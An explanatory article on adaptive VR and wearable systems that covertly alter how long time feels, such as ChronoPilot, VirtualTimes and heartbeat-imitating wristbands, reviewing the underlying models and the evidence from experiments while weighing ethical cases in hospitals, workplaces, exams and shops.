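# Adaptive Systems That Covertly Alter a User's Experience: How They Work and the Ethical Limits on Them

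## What an experience-altering system is

An experience-altering system measures something about a person's state, such as heart rate or brain activity, and changes what that person sees, hears or touches to alter how an experience feels. For example, a wait may feel shorter or a test less frightening. The person often does not notice the change while it happens. Most of these systems are research prototypes that run in virtual reality headsets or are worn on the wrist, and their designers usually aim to improve wellbeing or performance.

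ChronoPilot, a research project that the European Union funded from 2021 to 2025, tried to alter subjective time, which is how long an interval feels or how fast time seems to pass. Five minutes of boredom feel longer than five minutes of fun, and the researchers wanted to produce that difference on purpose. According to CORDIS's *Time will no longer be a passive, immutable factor* (CORDIS is the European Commission's public record of the research it funds), the goal was a prototype that would "extend or compress human subjective time adaptively, whenever required". The prototype would use patterns of light, sound and touch. Argiro Vatakis, of Panteion University in Greece, coordinated the work. The project's outputs, listed in CORDIS's *Modulating Human Subjective Time Experience*, include a vest and gauntlet that work through touch, two virtual workplaces and yearly reports on ethics.

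Accounts of the purpose differ slightly. CORDIS's *Manipulating time perception to improve well-being* describes it as improving wellbeing "and/or" productivity. Picard (2025), in *Extended Reality and Time Perception*, a doctoral thesis from inside the project, describes it as reducing stress and increasing flow, the state of being fully absorbed in an activity. These goals often go together, but a worker could become more productive without becoming happier, so someone has to choose whether the system pursues productivity or wellbeing.

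### The simulated workplaces and the proposed uses

Both of ChronoPilot's test scenarios were set in workplaces, partly because the project's planners expected robots to add to stress there. In the farming scenario, which Picard describes, a volunteer in a virtual reality headset looks after plants and prepares for an attack by pests. Danger zones on the display indicate that no attack is coming, that one may come after two and a half minutes, or that one will certainly come at an unknown moment. The volunteer decides where to station a drone that carries safe pesticide. If the pests then appear too far from the drone, the only quick remedy is an emergency pesticide that harms the plant. The scenario used uncertainty to create stress, and safe rounds in which the volunteer had nothing to do to create boredom.

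The industrial scenario simulates work on a production line. In Picard's version, volunteers work at a workbench in augmented reality, alone or with others, using tools to combine materials. Some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as holding a tool in place for five seconds while the pieces fuse. These steps also test time perception, so the researchers can measure a volunteer's sense of time without asking about it.

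ChronoPilot's members foresee uses well beyond volunteers in simulations. Vatakis told CORDIS that stimulation might help long-term hospital patients by making time seem to pass faster, and that it could also be used on night shifts or in industrial settings with mundane tasks. The University of Luxembourg's *Time perception is subjective* describes a planned wearable device that would make classes feel shorter and exams feel longer. In CORDIS's *Does time fly when working with robots?*, Julian Kaduk of the University of Konstanz imagines robots that would track a human colleague's sense of time and change their own behaviour to guide it, so that the person works better and makes decisions at better times.

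Picard is more doubtful than any of them. The thesis reports no evidence so far that changing time perception changes stress or flow, and concludes that a designer who wants to reduce stress would probably do better with a stimulus that acts on stress directly. Picard does allow for cases where time itself is the problem, such as a tedious wait or a deadline that someone keeps misjudging. The hospital patient and the bored worker are arguably such cases, so Picard's doubts narrow the project's scope but don't rule out its most natural uses.

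### The parts of such a system

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality, which replaces what a person sees, and augmented or mixed reality, which adds to it. XR suits experience-altering systems because a headset already controls much of what a person sees and hears, and a designer can alter any of it from one second to the next. But these systems don't need a headset, and some of the best-known examples are wristbands.

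A sensor is any instrument that measures the person, such as a wristband that records the pulse, a camera that follows the eyes, or a cap of electrodes that records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). A stimulus is anything the system presents to the senses, such as a pulsing object, a click or a vibration. Modulation means deliberately changing how something feels to a person by changing the stimuli the system presents.

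A closed-loop system measures a person's state, changes a stimulus in response, and measures again. Much modulation happens without a loop. A film composer, for example, tries to make a scene feel tense, but the score stays the same whether or not the audience is frightened. A closed-loop system would measure each viewer's pulse and adjust the music until the pulse reached a target.

The operator is whoever runs the system and chooses its target, such as an employer, a hospital, a company or the user. The same device can have different operators at different times. Doppel, a commercial wristband that vibrates like a heartbeat, normally lets the wearer choose the speed and strength. In the laboratory test reported in *The calming effect of a new wearable device* (Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), the experimenters set the speed and told wearers that the device measured blood pressure.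 The University of Luxembourg promises that users of ChronoPilot's wearable will have full control over it and can switch it on or off at will, which would make them its operators, at least in part. That promise may be harder to keep in a hospital ward or a factory, where an institution would probably buy the system and decide what it was for.

### The world, the belief and the feeling

Suppose a patient has to wait thirty minutes for a doctor. One way to improve the wait is to change the world, so that the doctor comes after twenty minutes. Another is to change what the patient believes, with a slow clock that shows twenty minutes when thirty have passed. A system could also change only how the thirty minutes feel, perhaps with music or with movement at the edge of vision.

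Researchers built the slow clock for VirtualTimes, another project on time in virtual reality, which aimed at therapy for conditions such as depression and schizophrenia as well as at general wellbeing. The University of Würzburg's *VIRTUALTIMES* describes the project's software platform, which includes a virtual waiting room whose clock can run faster or slower than real time. The clock is one of the platform's 18 virtual zeitgebers, external cues to the passage of time such as the sun's movement or a pendulum. The platform also has a field of stars that drifts past the viewer and changes automatically with the viewer's EEG. The stars don't show what time it is, so any effect they have is on the viewer's feeling of time passing.

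Beliefs and feelings about time can influence each other. A patient who feels that time has flown will probably guess that less of it has passed, and a patient who trusts the slow clock may come to feel less bored. But one can change without the other. In Kaduk's experiments with robot swarms, the robots' speed changed how fast time seemed to pass for the people working with them, but not their estimates of how long a session had lasted. The distinction matters for ethics because a person can correct a false belief about the time by looking at a watch. There is no such check on a feeling that the afternoon went quickly, and it is not obvious what it would mean to call that feeling false.

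A system can also change a person's feelings by changing the world around them. The robots Kaduk imagines really would slow down or speed up, so a worker watching them would see nothing untrue, but might not know why their speed had changed.

### From biofeedback to systems that act on the person

Machines that feed bodily signals back to people date from the 1960s. In the middle of that decade, the American psychologist Thomas Budzynski invented one of the first training systems based on the electrical activity of muscles. A Biofeedback Research Society followed in 1969, and its successor is the Association for Applied Psychophysiology and Biofeedback (AAPB). The standard definition, in AAPB's *About Biofeedback*, describes biofeedback as a process of learning in which instruments measure activity such as breathing, muscle tension or brainwaves and immediately show it to the person, who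 learns to change it. For example, someone might watch a trace of their heart rate, find that slow breathing lowers it, and practise until they can lower it at will. The change can then last after they stop using the instrument.

By the 1990s engineers were using the same signals for something else. Pope, Bartolome and Bogart (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted to know how much of a flight deck to automate without losing the crew's attention. They recorded people's EEG during a set of tasks and let the signal determine how much of the work was manual and how much automatic. The measure of engagement that worked best was a ratio:

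engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Each term in the ratio is the strength of the brain's electrical rhythms in one frequency band. Beta rhythms are the fastest and tend to accompany alert effort, while alpha and theta are slower and more typical of rest or drowsiness, so the ratio rises as a person becomes more engaged. To choose among candidate measures, Pope and colleagues ran the loop with both negative and positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the system countered changes in engagement by handing work back to the person when engagement fell and taking it over when engagement rose. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse. A good measure should make the loop stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback.

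This was a fully closed loop, and the person did not have to learn anything or even look at the signal. But the loop changed the task, which is part of the world, so a person who became more alert did so because there was more to do. ChronoPilot and VirtualTimes also use a closed loop, but theirs adjusts how the task feels and can leave the task unchanged.

Experience-altering systems differ from biofeedback mainly in that they regulate a person's state for them. Biofeedback only gives people information about their state, so it cannot work on someone who ignores it. BoostMeUp, by contrast, is a smartwatch program that simulates a heartbeat on the wrist. Costa explains in *Boostmeup* that users can concentrate on their tasks while the vibrations act on them, with no extra action required. This is convenient during an exam, but users need not learn any skill and may keep no benefit once the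 vibrations stop. Vatakis likewise told CORDIS that ChronoPilot's changes to the sense of time lasted only for short periods.

The term "biofeedback" is sometimes used more loosely than this. *Wearables in ADHD*, a 2025 review of devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, classifies Doppel as biofeedback. Azevedo and colleagues say explicitly that their use of Doppel was not biofeedback, because the vibrations did not track the wearer's heart from moment to moment and they did not ask anyone to attend to the rhythm or control it. Genuine biofeedback now runs on the same hardware. *Smartwatches for emotion regulation* (2026) treats the watch as a source of information that can help learners manage their own emotions. Identical watches in one classroom could show one student a racing pulse and imitate a calm one for another.

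### Four cases

The ethical questions depend heavily on who is using a system on whom, and four cases bring out most of the differences.

Vatakis proposes using stimulation in hospital rooms to make the days feel shorter for long-term patients. The ChronoPilot project did not test this on patients, and its effects were far too short-lived to cover a stay of several weeks. The hospital would be the operator. The patient has the most obvious reason to want the change, since the slow passage of time is a large part of what makes a long stay unpleasant, but may also be in a poor position to refuse it or to leave.

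A system makes a production-line worker's shift feel shorter than it is. This case is partly experimental because ChronoPilot simulated the workplace, but the participants were volunteers doing short tasks, and the application to real shifts is again only a proposal. The operator is the employer, who stands to gain if a less bored worker produces more. The worker is paid by the hour and still works all eight hours, however long they feel.

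Of the four examples, the wristband that imitates a slow, calm heartbeat while an anxious student takes a test has the most direct experimental support. Jean Costa and a team at Cornell University first built EmotionCheck, a watch-like device for calming students in stressful situations. When the wearer's heart rate rises, it vibrates at a pace slightly slower than their real pulse. Costa told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid*, 2018) that when wearers aren't thinking about the vibrations, they feel as if the vibrations were their own pulse. BoostMeUp followed the same principle. Costa reports an experiment in which 72 people took maths tests under pressure. Those who felt a slow rhythm became less anxious and did better, while a fast rhythm had the opposite effects.

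The experiment by Azevedo and colleagues points the same way. They told 52 volunteers to prepare a speech for an audience of strangers. All wore Doppel, but it vibrated for only 25, at a rate about 20 per cent slower than their resting pulse. After the preparation, that group averaged 38 on an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80, against 47 for the others, and their skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, had risen less. Their hearts beat no more slowly than the others'. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind Doppel. The comparison group also felt no vibration, so the result cannot show that a heartbeat works better than some other gentle rhythm. An eight-week trial summarised in *Wearables in ADHD* gives some reason to doubt that it does. The trial compared vibrations linked to the wearer's heart rate with fixed patterns in 49 young adults with ADHD. Both groups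 became less anxious and more focused, with no significant difference between them. So the calming effect seems fairly credible, but there is much less support for the idea that the vibration must imitate the wearer's own heart. The student's case also involves both belief and feeling, because a student who takes the vibration for a real pulse has a false belief about their own body.

The last case is hypothetical. A shopper in a virtual store stays longer than intended because the store makes time seem to pass faster, so that a forty-minute visit feels like twenty. When eye tracking detects that the shopper is losing interest, the system changes the lighting, the music and the speed of a virtual sun. The company runs the system to increase sales, and the shopper has not asked for it. Yet the change in experience is much the same as the one Vatakis proposes for the patient, and the equipment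 could be identical. An objection to the store based only on the technique would therefore also apply to the hospital.

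## How the sense of time can be changed

The body has no organ that senses time the way the eye senses light. The brain has to work out how long something lasted from other signals, so its estimates are easy to disturb. Designers who want to change these estimates need some idea of how the brain makes them, and most rely on two related models.

### The internal clock and the attentional gate

*Time Perception in Virtual Reality* (Syrigou, Stoforou and Kourtesis, 2025) describes the internal clock model, in which a pacemaker in the brain emits a stream of pulses. When an interval begins, a switch lets the pulses through to an accumulator, which counts them. When the interval ends, the person judges its length by comparing the total with totals remembered from earlier intervals. A higher total makes the interval seem longer. Caffeine, stimulant drugs and excitement speed up the pacemaker, so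 more pulses collect in a minute and the minute seems longer. Sedatives and tiredness slow it down.

The attentional gate model adds a gate between the clock's pacemaker and accumulator to explain why a thrilling film seems short, even though excitement should make it seem long. The gate opens wider the more attention a person pays to time. Fewer pulses therefore reach the accumulator when someone is absorbed in a game than when they have nothing to do in a waiting room, and the same interval seems shorter.

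Some invented numbers show how the two parts combine. Suppose the pacemaker normally emits 10 pulses a second and a person has learned to treat 600 counted pulses as a minute. Then:

judged seconds = true seconds × (pulses per second / 10) × share of pulses that pass the gate

A calm person who attends fully to time judges a minute correctly. If a game takes up some of their attention and only 75 per cent of the pulses get through, the minute seems to last 45 seconds. If fear speeds the pacemaker up to 12 pulses a second and the gate stays open, the minute seems to last 72 seconds. If they are both frightened and absorbed in the game, it seems to last 54 seconds.

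In the clock-and-gate model, fear can make a minute feel longer or shorter, depending on how much attention it draws away from time. This flexibility is also the model's main weakness, because someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a pacemaker speed and a gate width to fit it. There is also little direct evidence for the model's parts. Bansal, Weech and Barnett-Cowan (2019), in *Movement-Contingent Time Flow in Virtual Reality Causes Temporal Recalibration*, note the lack of compelling evidence from living brains for a pacing signal. They also describe rival models in which the brain reads time from changing patterns of neural firing, without pulses. The clock-and-gate model can still help a designer guess what a stimulus might do, but the designer would have to test each guess.

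### How long it lasted and how fast it went

In Kaduk's robot experiments, the feeling of time passing changed while estimates of duration stayed the same. The two can also move in opposite directions. In *Workout at a virtual gym* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 28 people sat on or pedalled an exercise bike while watching an animated figure do squats. The trials lasted 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and the figure did 19, 28 or 38 squats a minute. After each trial, the volunteers estimated its length in seconds and rated how fast time had passed on a seven-point scale.

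Volunteers judged trials with the fastest squats to be about a fifth longer than trials with the slowest. But they also felt that time had gone faster. Among those sitting still, the average rating of time's speed rose from 3.1 to 5.5. Ke and colleagues suggest that rapid movement raises the estimate of duration, while time feels faster because the twenty squats finish sooner than expected. Some volunteers may simply have rated the speed of the squats. Either way, evidence that a company's workers felt the afternoon pass faster would not show that it seemed shorter to them.

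People's judgments of time also depend on whether they know in advance that they will have to make them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Zeitgebers-Based User Time Perception Analysis and Data-Driven Modeling via Transformer in VR*, distinguish between prospective and retrospective timing. In prospective timing, people know beforehand, and their judgment depends mostly on attention. In retrospective timing, they are asked unexpectedly afterwards and have to reconstruct the interval from memory. According to Niknam, Duraisamy and colleagues (2025), in *Brain Signatures of Time Perception in Virtual Reality*, demanding mental work usually shortens prospective judgments and lengthens retrospective ones. A busy day might therefore seem short while it lasts but long when the worker looks back on it in the evening.

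Researchers usually choose prospective timing, in which volunteers know in advance that they will have to judge an interval, partly because anyone who has been asked to do this once will expect to be asked again. But knowing this makes volunteers pay attention to time, and a patient or worker whose sense of time is being covertly changed may not be doing so. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who are unusually alert to time.

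### Timing tasks and the error formula

Experimenters measure subjective time with a few different tasks, and the same experience can raise the raw numbers in one task and lower them in another.

| Task | What the person does | Sign that time seemed short or fast |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal estimation | States how long an interval lasted | The number is too low |
| Production | Signals when a set time, such as 60 seconds, seems to have passed | The signal comes too late |
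| Reproduction | Watches an interval, then makes one of equal length | The copy is too short |
| Paired comparison | Picks the longer of two intervals | The person picks the other one |
| Passage rating | Rates how fast time went | The rating is high |

Production often causes confusion because people produce a long interval when time seems short to them. In the numerical example above, the absorbed person counts only 7.5 pulses a second, and so needs 80 seconds to reach the 600 that stand for a minute. Reproduction can fail to reveal a change in the sense of time. If a drug sped up the pacemaker both while a person watched the interval and while they copied it, the two errors would cancel out and the copy would be accurate.

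To compare intervals of different lengths, Niknam and colleagues use the normalized estimation error:

normalized estimation error = (estimated duration − true duration) / true duration

If someone judges a 6-second event to have lasted 4.5 seconds, the score is (4.5 − 6) / 6 = −0.25, an underestimate of a quarter. If they judge a 2-second event to have lasted 2.5 seconds, the score is +0.25. A score of zero means the estimate was right.

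### Forty-two short events

The experiment by Niknam and colleagues, partly funded by ChronoPilot, is a good test of how easily a designer can change these judgments, because it tried many methods on the same people. The team recruited 36 volunteers and analysed data from 33. Each wore a virtual reality headset over an EEG cap, which recorded the brain activity that accompanied each kind of error. The volunteers judged 42 events lasting 2, 4 or 6 seconds, setting a slider from 0 to 12 seconds after each one. The researchers told them not to count.

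There were five kinds of modulator, each meant to alter subjective time in a different way:

- For emotion, people saw four photographs that were pleasant and exciting, pleasant and calm, unpleasant and calm, or neutral.
- For mental effort, they counted red balls, with or without similar objects to confuse them.
- For surprise, they watched nine rotating green cubes, one of which might be darker than the rest, or red and motionless.
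- For magnitude, they heard a speech by Barack Obama at natural, raised or lowered pitch.
- For expectation, they watched a progress bar that moved quickly or slowly.

In a further control condition, they looked at a blank black screen in silence.

The researchers compared each version with the blank screen and, where they could, with a matched control, an ordinary version of the same display. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the results below, a positive number means the event seemed longer than its comparison, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

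| Event | Against the blank screen | Against the matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, exciting pictures | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Pleasant, calm pictures | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Unpleasant, calm pictures | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Neutral pictures | 0.27* | (control) |
| Counting, easy | 0.53* | −0.06 |
| Counting, medium | 0.55* | (control) |
| Counting, hard | 0.33* | −0.22 |
| Cubes, one darker | 0.51* | 0.23 |
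| Cubes, one red and still | 0.43* | 0.12 |
| Cubes, all alike | 0.37* | (control) |
| Speech, high pitch | 0.63* | 0.20 |
| Speech, low pitch | 0.11 | −0.53* |
| Speech, natural pitch | 0.59* | (control) |
| Progress bar, fast | 0.28* | 0.34* (against the slow bar) |
| Progress bar, slow | −0.05 | (no separate control) |

Ten of the fifteen displays seemed longer than the blank screen, but people strongly underestimated how long the blank screen lasted, so almost anything would have seemed long beside it. Even identical green cubes, which included no surprise, and a speech at its natural pitch seemed longer. These comparisons mostly show that a few seconds with something in them seem longer than a few empty seconds. Testing whether emotion or surprise changes subjective time requires comparing emotional pictures with neutral ones and odd cubes with ordinary ones, and those differences were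 too small to detect.

Only two effects survived the fairer comparison. The low-pitched speech seemed shorter than the natural one, and the fast progress bar seemed longer than the slow one. The speech result is the more secure, since among 25 comparisons one would expect about one to look significant by chance, and the evidence for the progress bar was weaker. Even so, pitch may not be what mattered. The researchers lowered it by halving the sampling rate, which would normally slow the words as well. (The 0.20 for high pitch is probably a misprint for 0.02, because the test statistic beside it is close to zero.)

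People underestimated the length of 57 per cent of the events, overestimated 24 per cent and came within a tenth of a second on the rest. Niknam and colleagues take the high share of underestimates as a sign that virtual reality compresses time. But nobody judged the same events without a headset, so the experiment can't show whether the headset caused the underestimates.

### Whether virtual reality makes time fly

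In 2021, Grayson Mullen and Nicolas Davidenko asked people to play a maze game, in a headset and on an ordinary screen, and to stop when they thought five minutes had passed. Players let more time go by in virtual reality, an effect that researchers call time compression. But the effect depended on the order of play. Manfredi and Dal Lago (2024) point out in *Can time flow differently if you are a virtual reality newcomer?* that it appeared in people's first session, while the second showed the opposite.

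*When virtual reality makes time fly (and when it doesn’t)* (Mullen, 2025) describes Mullen's later, failed attempts to repeat the result. With a larger group, better screens and a virtual maze shrunk to match the one on the monitor, people overestimated the time they spent in the headset. With the original equipment and maze, they neither overestimated nor underestimated it. The results on the monitor had hardly changed between experiments, but those in virtual reality had, and Mullen suspected that the size of the maze was the reason. In a final experiment with small, medium and large mazes, people tended to underestimate time in the large maze and overestimate it in the small one, but the effect was small.

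Novelty may also play a part. Manfredi and Dal Lago asked people to explore a virtual place for what felt like four minutes, either in a headset or on a monitor. Those in the headset stayed longer, and the difference seemed greater among people with little experience of virtual reality. If that is right, the effect might largely fade within weeks for an employee who wore a headset every day.

Bogon, Högerl and colleagues (2023), in *Validating virtual reality for time perception research*, found no change in the sense of time itself. They built a virtual copy of their laboratory, and 35 participants did two tasks in both the real room and the copy. In one task, participants produced intervals of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. In the other, they produced the time an upturned bottle would take to empty from various levels. If virtual reality altered the sense of time itself, the results of both tasks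 should have shifted, but only the bottle estimates did, by about 6 per cent, with participants allowing longer in the virtual room. For the intervals in seconds, the data were 5.5 times more likely if virtual reality made no difference than if it made one.

Bogon and colleagues conclude that people had changed their expectations of the bottle. They compare this to guessing how long a stone would take to fall on the moon. A longer guess reflects a belief about gravity, not that time runs differently there. The same doubt applies to many experiments that alter the speed of virtual events, because volunteers may just have learned how the virtual world works.

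This is good evidence that a headset alone does little to the sense of time over a few seconds. A more interesting scene than a copy of a laboratory might still have an effect. *Some Times Fly* (Niknam, Picard and colleagues, 2024) tested a virtual park in which 30 people spent periods of 30, 50 and 70 seconds. In some trials they had virtual hands and picked up cubes to read numbers on them. In others they looked on from above, through a black frame, and the numbers appeared on a screen. They gave shorter estimates when they were active. Adding joggers, office workers and birdsong had no consistent effect. Active users also remembered the numbers slightly less well than people who passively watched an empty park, so making time seem shorter may slightly reduce attention to other things.

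The closest evidence to the hospital case is a study, cited by Ke and colleagues, in which breast cancer patients who wore headsets during chemotherapy underestimated the length of their treatment by 28 per cent. This is a large effect, and one that patients would welcome, but a good film might have shortened their sense of time as much.

### Emotional scenes

Syrigou and colleagues, who describe the two models above, also tested them in an experiment. They sent 54 adults through three virtual places for about five minutes each: a Japanese garden with flute music, a plain silent room, and a dark sewer with the sound of rats. On average, people overestimated their time in the garden by 76 seconds and in the plain room by 29 seconds, and underestimated their time in the sewer by 11 seconds. The normalized errors were about +0.25, +0.10 and −0.04, respectively.

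Laboratory studies more often find the reverse, that pleasant things make time seem shorter and threatening ones make it seem longer. Syrigou and colleagues argue that the sewer took up so much attention that it narrowed the gate, and that this outweighed any speeding up of the pacemaker. Pupil size, which they measured as a sign of arousal and attention, was largest in the sewer, but it was also much larger in the garden than in the plain room. If wide pupils mean that a scene has drawn attention away from time, time in the garden should have seemed shorter than in the room, but it seemed longer. The places also differed in sound, colour and whether people carried a torch, so emotion may not have been the cause.

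People felt best in the garden, where time seemed to pass most slowly, and worst in the sewer, where it seemed to pass fastest. Making a wait calmer may therefore not make it feel shorter. Li and colleagues found something similar when they asked 56 people in a virtual lounge to indicate when 60 seconds had passed, some of them while solving puzzles, and to rate the experience. The longer a person's minute ran beyond their own baseline, the more present and engaged they said they felt, but their ratings of emotion were unrelated to the minute's length. When time seems to pass quickly, it may be a sign that someone is absorbed, even in something they dislike.

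Li and colleagues also changed the colour of the lights and the tempo of the music. People let more time pass under red light than under white, and less under blue. They also let more time pass with slow music, though tempo made no significant difference relative to baseline for those without a puzzle. The explanation for the colours shows how easily the clock model can be adjusted to fit a result. Li and colleagues first cited research in which red light raises arousal, which should make time seem longer. When red light made time seem shorter, they said that blue light raises arousal instead.

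### Vibration on the wrist

A wristband could alter the sense of time in places where a headset can't. In *Exploring Tactile Stimuli from a Wrist-Worn Device to Manipulate Subjective Time*, Shirai, Futami and Murao (2022) gave 30 people different patterns of vibration, each lasting 10 seconds. Before each pattern, the volunteers sat through 10 seconds without vibration and were told how long it was. After the pattern, they estimated how long the vibration had lasted.

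Eleven pulses made the 10-second period seem to last 11.67 seconds, almost 17 per cent too long. The other five patterns, with fewer pulses or different spacing, produced averages between 9.37 and 9.87 seconds. Shirai and colleagues combine the extremes into a range of about 23 per cent, from −6 to +17, but most of that range comes from the eleven-pulse pattern. The other five patterns did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no good reason to choose one of them to make time seem shorter.

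The lengthening fits the filled-duration illusion, in which an interval seems longer when more happens in it. Counting could also explain it, more simply. The eleven pulses came about once a second, so a volunteer who noticed this could have counted them and answered 11. Most of the proposed uses, from hospital wards to production lines, depend on making time seem shorter.

### A sun that made no difference

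A designer might also change people's sense of time through zeitgebers, the external cues to time that VirtualTimes built into its waiting room. If people judge time by the sky, changing the speed of the sun might change how long a period seems to last. In 2016 Schatzschneider, Bruder and Steinicke reported some support for this. People who sat in a virtual landscape with nothing to do gave longer estimates of duration when the sun stood still than when it moved at its natural speed.

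Sabat, Haładus and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive load, fatigue and aversive simulator symptoms but not manipulated zeitgebers*, tried to repeat the finding with 37 people. Each completed eight six-minute trials, in a headset or at a monitor, with a still or moving sun, and with or without a memory task. The sun's movement made no difference to time estimates, and a Bayesian analysis shifted the odds by a factor of about 17 in favour of leaving it out of the explanation. The memory task shortened estimates (Cohen's d = 0.59). People who were tired or felt sick from the display gave longer estimates.

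The tiredness may help explain the failure to replicate. Everyone in the 2016 experiment used the monitor first and the headset second, so any effect of the headset can't be separated from the effect of having sat there longer. Sabat and colleagues put the conditions in random order. But their trials lasted six minutes rather than ten, and they admit that the sun may need longer to have an effect. At its natural speed, the sun moves only 1.5 degrees in six minutes, about three times its own width, which many people would not notice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against an effect of a natural sun over a few minutes, but it provides little evidence about a sun that moves much faster, or about a false clock, which works through belief.

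### After the headset comes off

Some changes might outlast the system that caused them. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a shooting game in which events slowed to an eighth of normal speed when players kept their head and hands still, and ran at normal speed when they moved quickly. Twelve people played this version and thirteen played the ordinary game, in two ten-minute sessions. Six others threw foam balls into buckets, to check whether exercise alone had any effect.

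Before and after playing a game or throwing a ball, participants watched a dot circle on a laptop screen and then reproduced its movement. After the altered game, their reproductions of a 6-second interval were about 0.9 seconds (roughly 15 per cent) shorter than before. Their reproductions of intervals under two seconds showed no clear change. Neither the ordinary game nor the ball-throwing had any significant after-effect.

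The shift appeared only when people copied the dot by moving a mouse in a circle, not when they marked the interval with two clicks and kept still in between. Bansal and colleagues infer that players had learned a new link between movement and time, and perceived time as passing more slowly when they were still than when they moved. The effect was narrower than a general change in the sense of time, and far weaker than the eightfold slowing that caused it.

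Still, the shift carried over to a different task on a different screen after only ten minutes of play. A person who had just left such a system might misjudge the timing of a movement, which could matter when crossing a road or working beside a machine. The researchers tested people straight after the game and reported no later follow-up, so the shift may have faded within the hour or lasted longer. A cautious operator would want to know how long it lasts before letting anyone go back to driving a forklift. The risk seems to come from systems that change how the world responds to a person's own movements, since ordinary virtual reality did not cause the shift.

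### From seconds to a working shift

When these methods work, they typically shift the average judgment of time by 5 to 25 per cent, but individuals vary by more than that. In the experiment by Syrigou and colleagues, the average estimates for the garden and the sewer differed by 86 seconds, but the standard deviation within each place was over 100 seconds, and some people underestimated their time in the garden by four minutes. A stimulus that makes time feel shorter for most people could easily make it feel longer for someone else. This is the best argument for measuring each user and adjusting the stimulus, as a closed-loop system would.

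The most dependable way to make time seem shorter is to give people something absorbing to do. Sabat and colleagues found this effect over six minutes. Li and colleagues found it over one minute, with 86 per cent of the volunteers who were given a puzzle underestimating the time. But this method changes what a person is doing, and it is neither new nor covert. The evidence is much weaker for subtler methods that keep the task the same and adjust the lights, the sky or a vibration.

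There is even less evidence that these effects last. *The Role of Temporality in Virtual Reality Interventions for Depressive Episodes* (Saroka, Jędrejek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on virtual reality, depression and the experience of time. Only two dealt with time explicitly, and most of the research was exploratory and reported short-term effects. Time often seems to slow or stop for people with depression, so if researchers had found a lasting way to make it feel faster, it would probably appear in this research.

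An eight-hour shift is 4,800 times as long as the longest event in the main experiment by Niknam and colleagues, and 48 times as long as the ten-minute trials with the virtual sun. If a 15 per cent reduction carried over, the shift would feel 72 minutes shorter, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would. People judge longer periods more from memory and less from moment-to-moment attention, and the same activity can lengthen one kind of estimate while shortening the other. Workers also get tired, which lengthened estimates in the sun experiment. They get used to the equipment, and they can tell the time from clocks, lunch breaks and colleagues.

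Results for intervals of seconds are still useful for choosing which stimuli to try. They may also apply fairly directly to short waits, such as an injection or a loading screen. For a whole shift, changing how fast time seems to pass is probably more promising than changing how long people think the shift has lasted, because people can check a clock. To test this, researchers would have to ask people at the end of real working days how fast the day seemed to pass, over several weeks, with the stimulation on for some days and off for others.

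## How a system reads a person's state and responds

A closed-loop system could in principle adjust the stimulus to each user, but only based on what it can measure. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to measure someone's sense of time without asking them or giving them a timing task.

### One turn of the loop

As CORDIS describes it, ChronoPilot's loop had six steps:

1. Before the task, the researchers recorded a baseline, including the volunteer's heart rate, while the volunteer was neither stressed nor bored.
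2. During the task, sensors sent data about the volunteer's body to an algorithm.
3. The algorithm used changes in the data to infer whether the volunteer was understimulated or overstimulated. The researchers also asked the volunteer to estimate how long an activity had lasted.
4. They compared the results with the baseline.
5. If the volunteer had moved away from the baseline, they applied sounds, vibrations or visual effects, such as a pulsing object, to compress or expand the sense of time.
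6. They measured again to see whether the volunteer had returned to the baseline or needed more stimulation.

*From Adaptation to Intelligence* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 142 studies of virtual reality that adapts to its user, describes much the same sequence. Researchers most often used EEG, eye trackers and skin conductance electrodes.

The fourth step requires a target, and ChronoPilot's members describe two. In CORDIS's account, the target is the volunteer's own baseline. *Automatic Classification of Subjective Time Perception Using Multi-modal Physiological Data* (Aust, Balta and colleagues, 2024) includes a diagram of the planned device in which the target is the "user's desired time perception for maximal productivity and well-being". A system that aims for the baseline can stop once the person is back to normal, whereas one that aims for maximal productivity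 might keep acting on someone who already feels fine. The designer also cannot determine the ideal sense of time by measurement.

The fifth step requires a rule for choosing the stimulus. *Bionic Vision as Neuroadaptive XR* (Beyeler, 2025) proposes a closed-loop design for artificial vision that would start with fixed rules and only gradually introduce software that learns which choices work. The same approach would make sense for altering a user's sense of time, where the effects of most stimuli are small and uncertain. But software that learns by trial and error will sometimes choose stimuli that don't work, and the user will experience those too.

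### What ChronoPilot has reported

According to CORDIS, the team showed in both workplace scenarios that stimulation could influence time perception and potentially benefit wellbeing and performance. The account omits the size of the effects, the number of participants and what the researchers compared the loop with.

The project's other publications add little about the loop as a whole. In 2024 Aust and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet attempted closed-loop control of time perception. In a thesis dated October 2025, Picard describes two pilot experiments with such a loop as ongoing work and gives no results. The project's outputs on CORDIS include a report on "auto-adaptive" modulation, two evaluations of the final prototype, and 28 journal and conference papers. Judging by their titles, the papers cover stimuli, sensors, software and the psychology of time, and none is a trial of the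 complete loop. The public evidence that the loop works therefore comes mainly from a short summary.

Picard describes a single-person version of the pilots, in which a volunteer does simulated production work while wearing a sensor and a vibrating vest. A program called the controller estimates stress from the sensor data. It assesses the volunteer's sense of time through tasks hidden in the work, such as heating a tool on a hot plate and later reproducing how long this took. The controller can then start emotional music, clicks, rhythmic visual pulses or a vignette, which alters the edges of the view.

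The virtual farm study produced actual results, although it had no closed loop. The researchers chose stimuli in advance for each level of danger, aiming to make the threatening rounds more relaxing and the safe rounds less boring. Instead, the stimuli made people less bored and less relaxed in every kind of round. Picard suggests that any new stimulus might have done this, whatever its effect on time. A closed loop should detect such a mistake, but only if its sensors can distinguish a relaxed person from a bored one.

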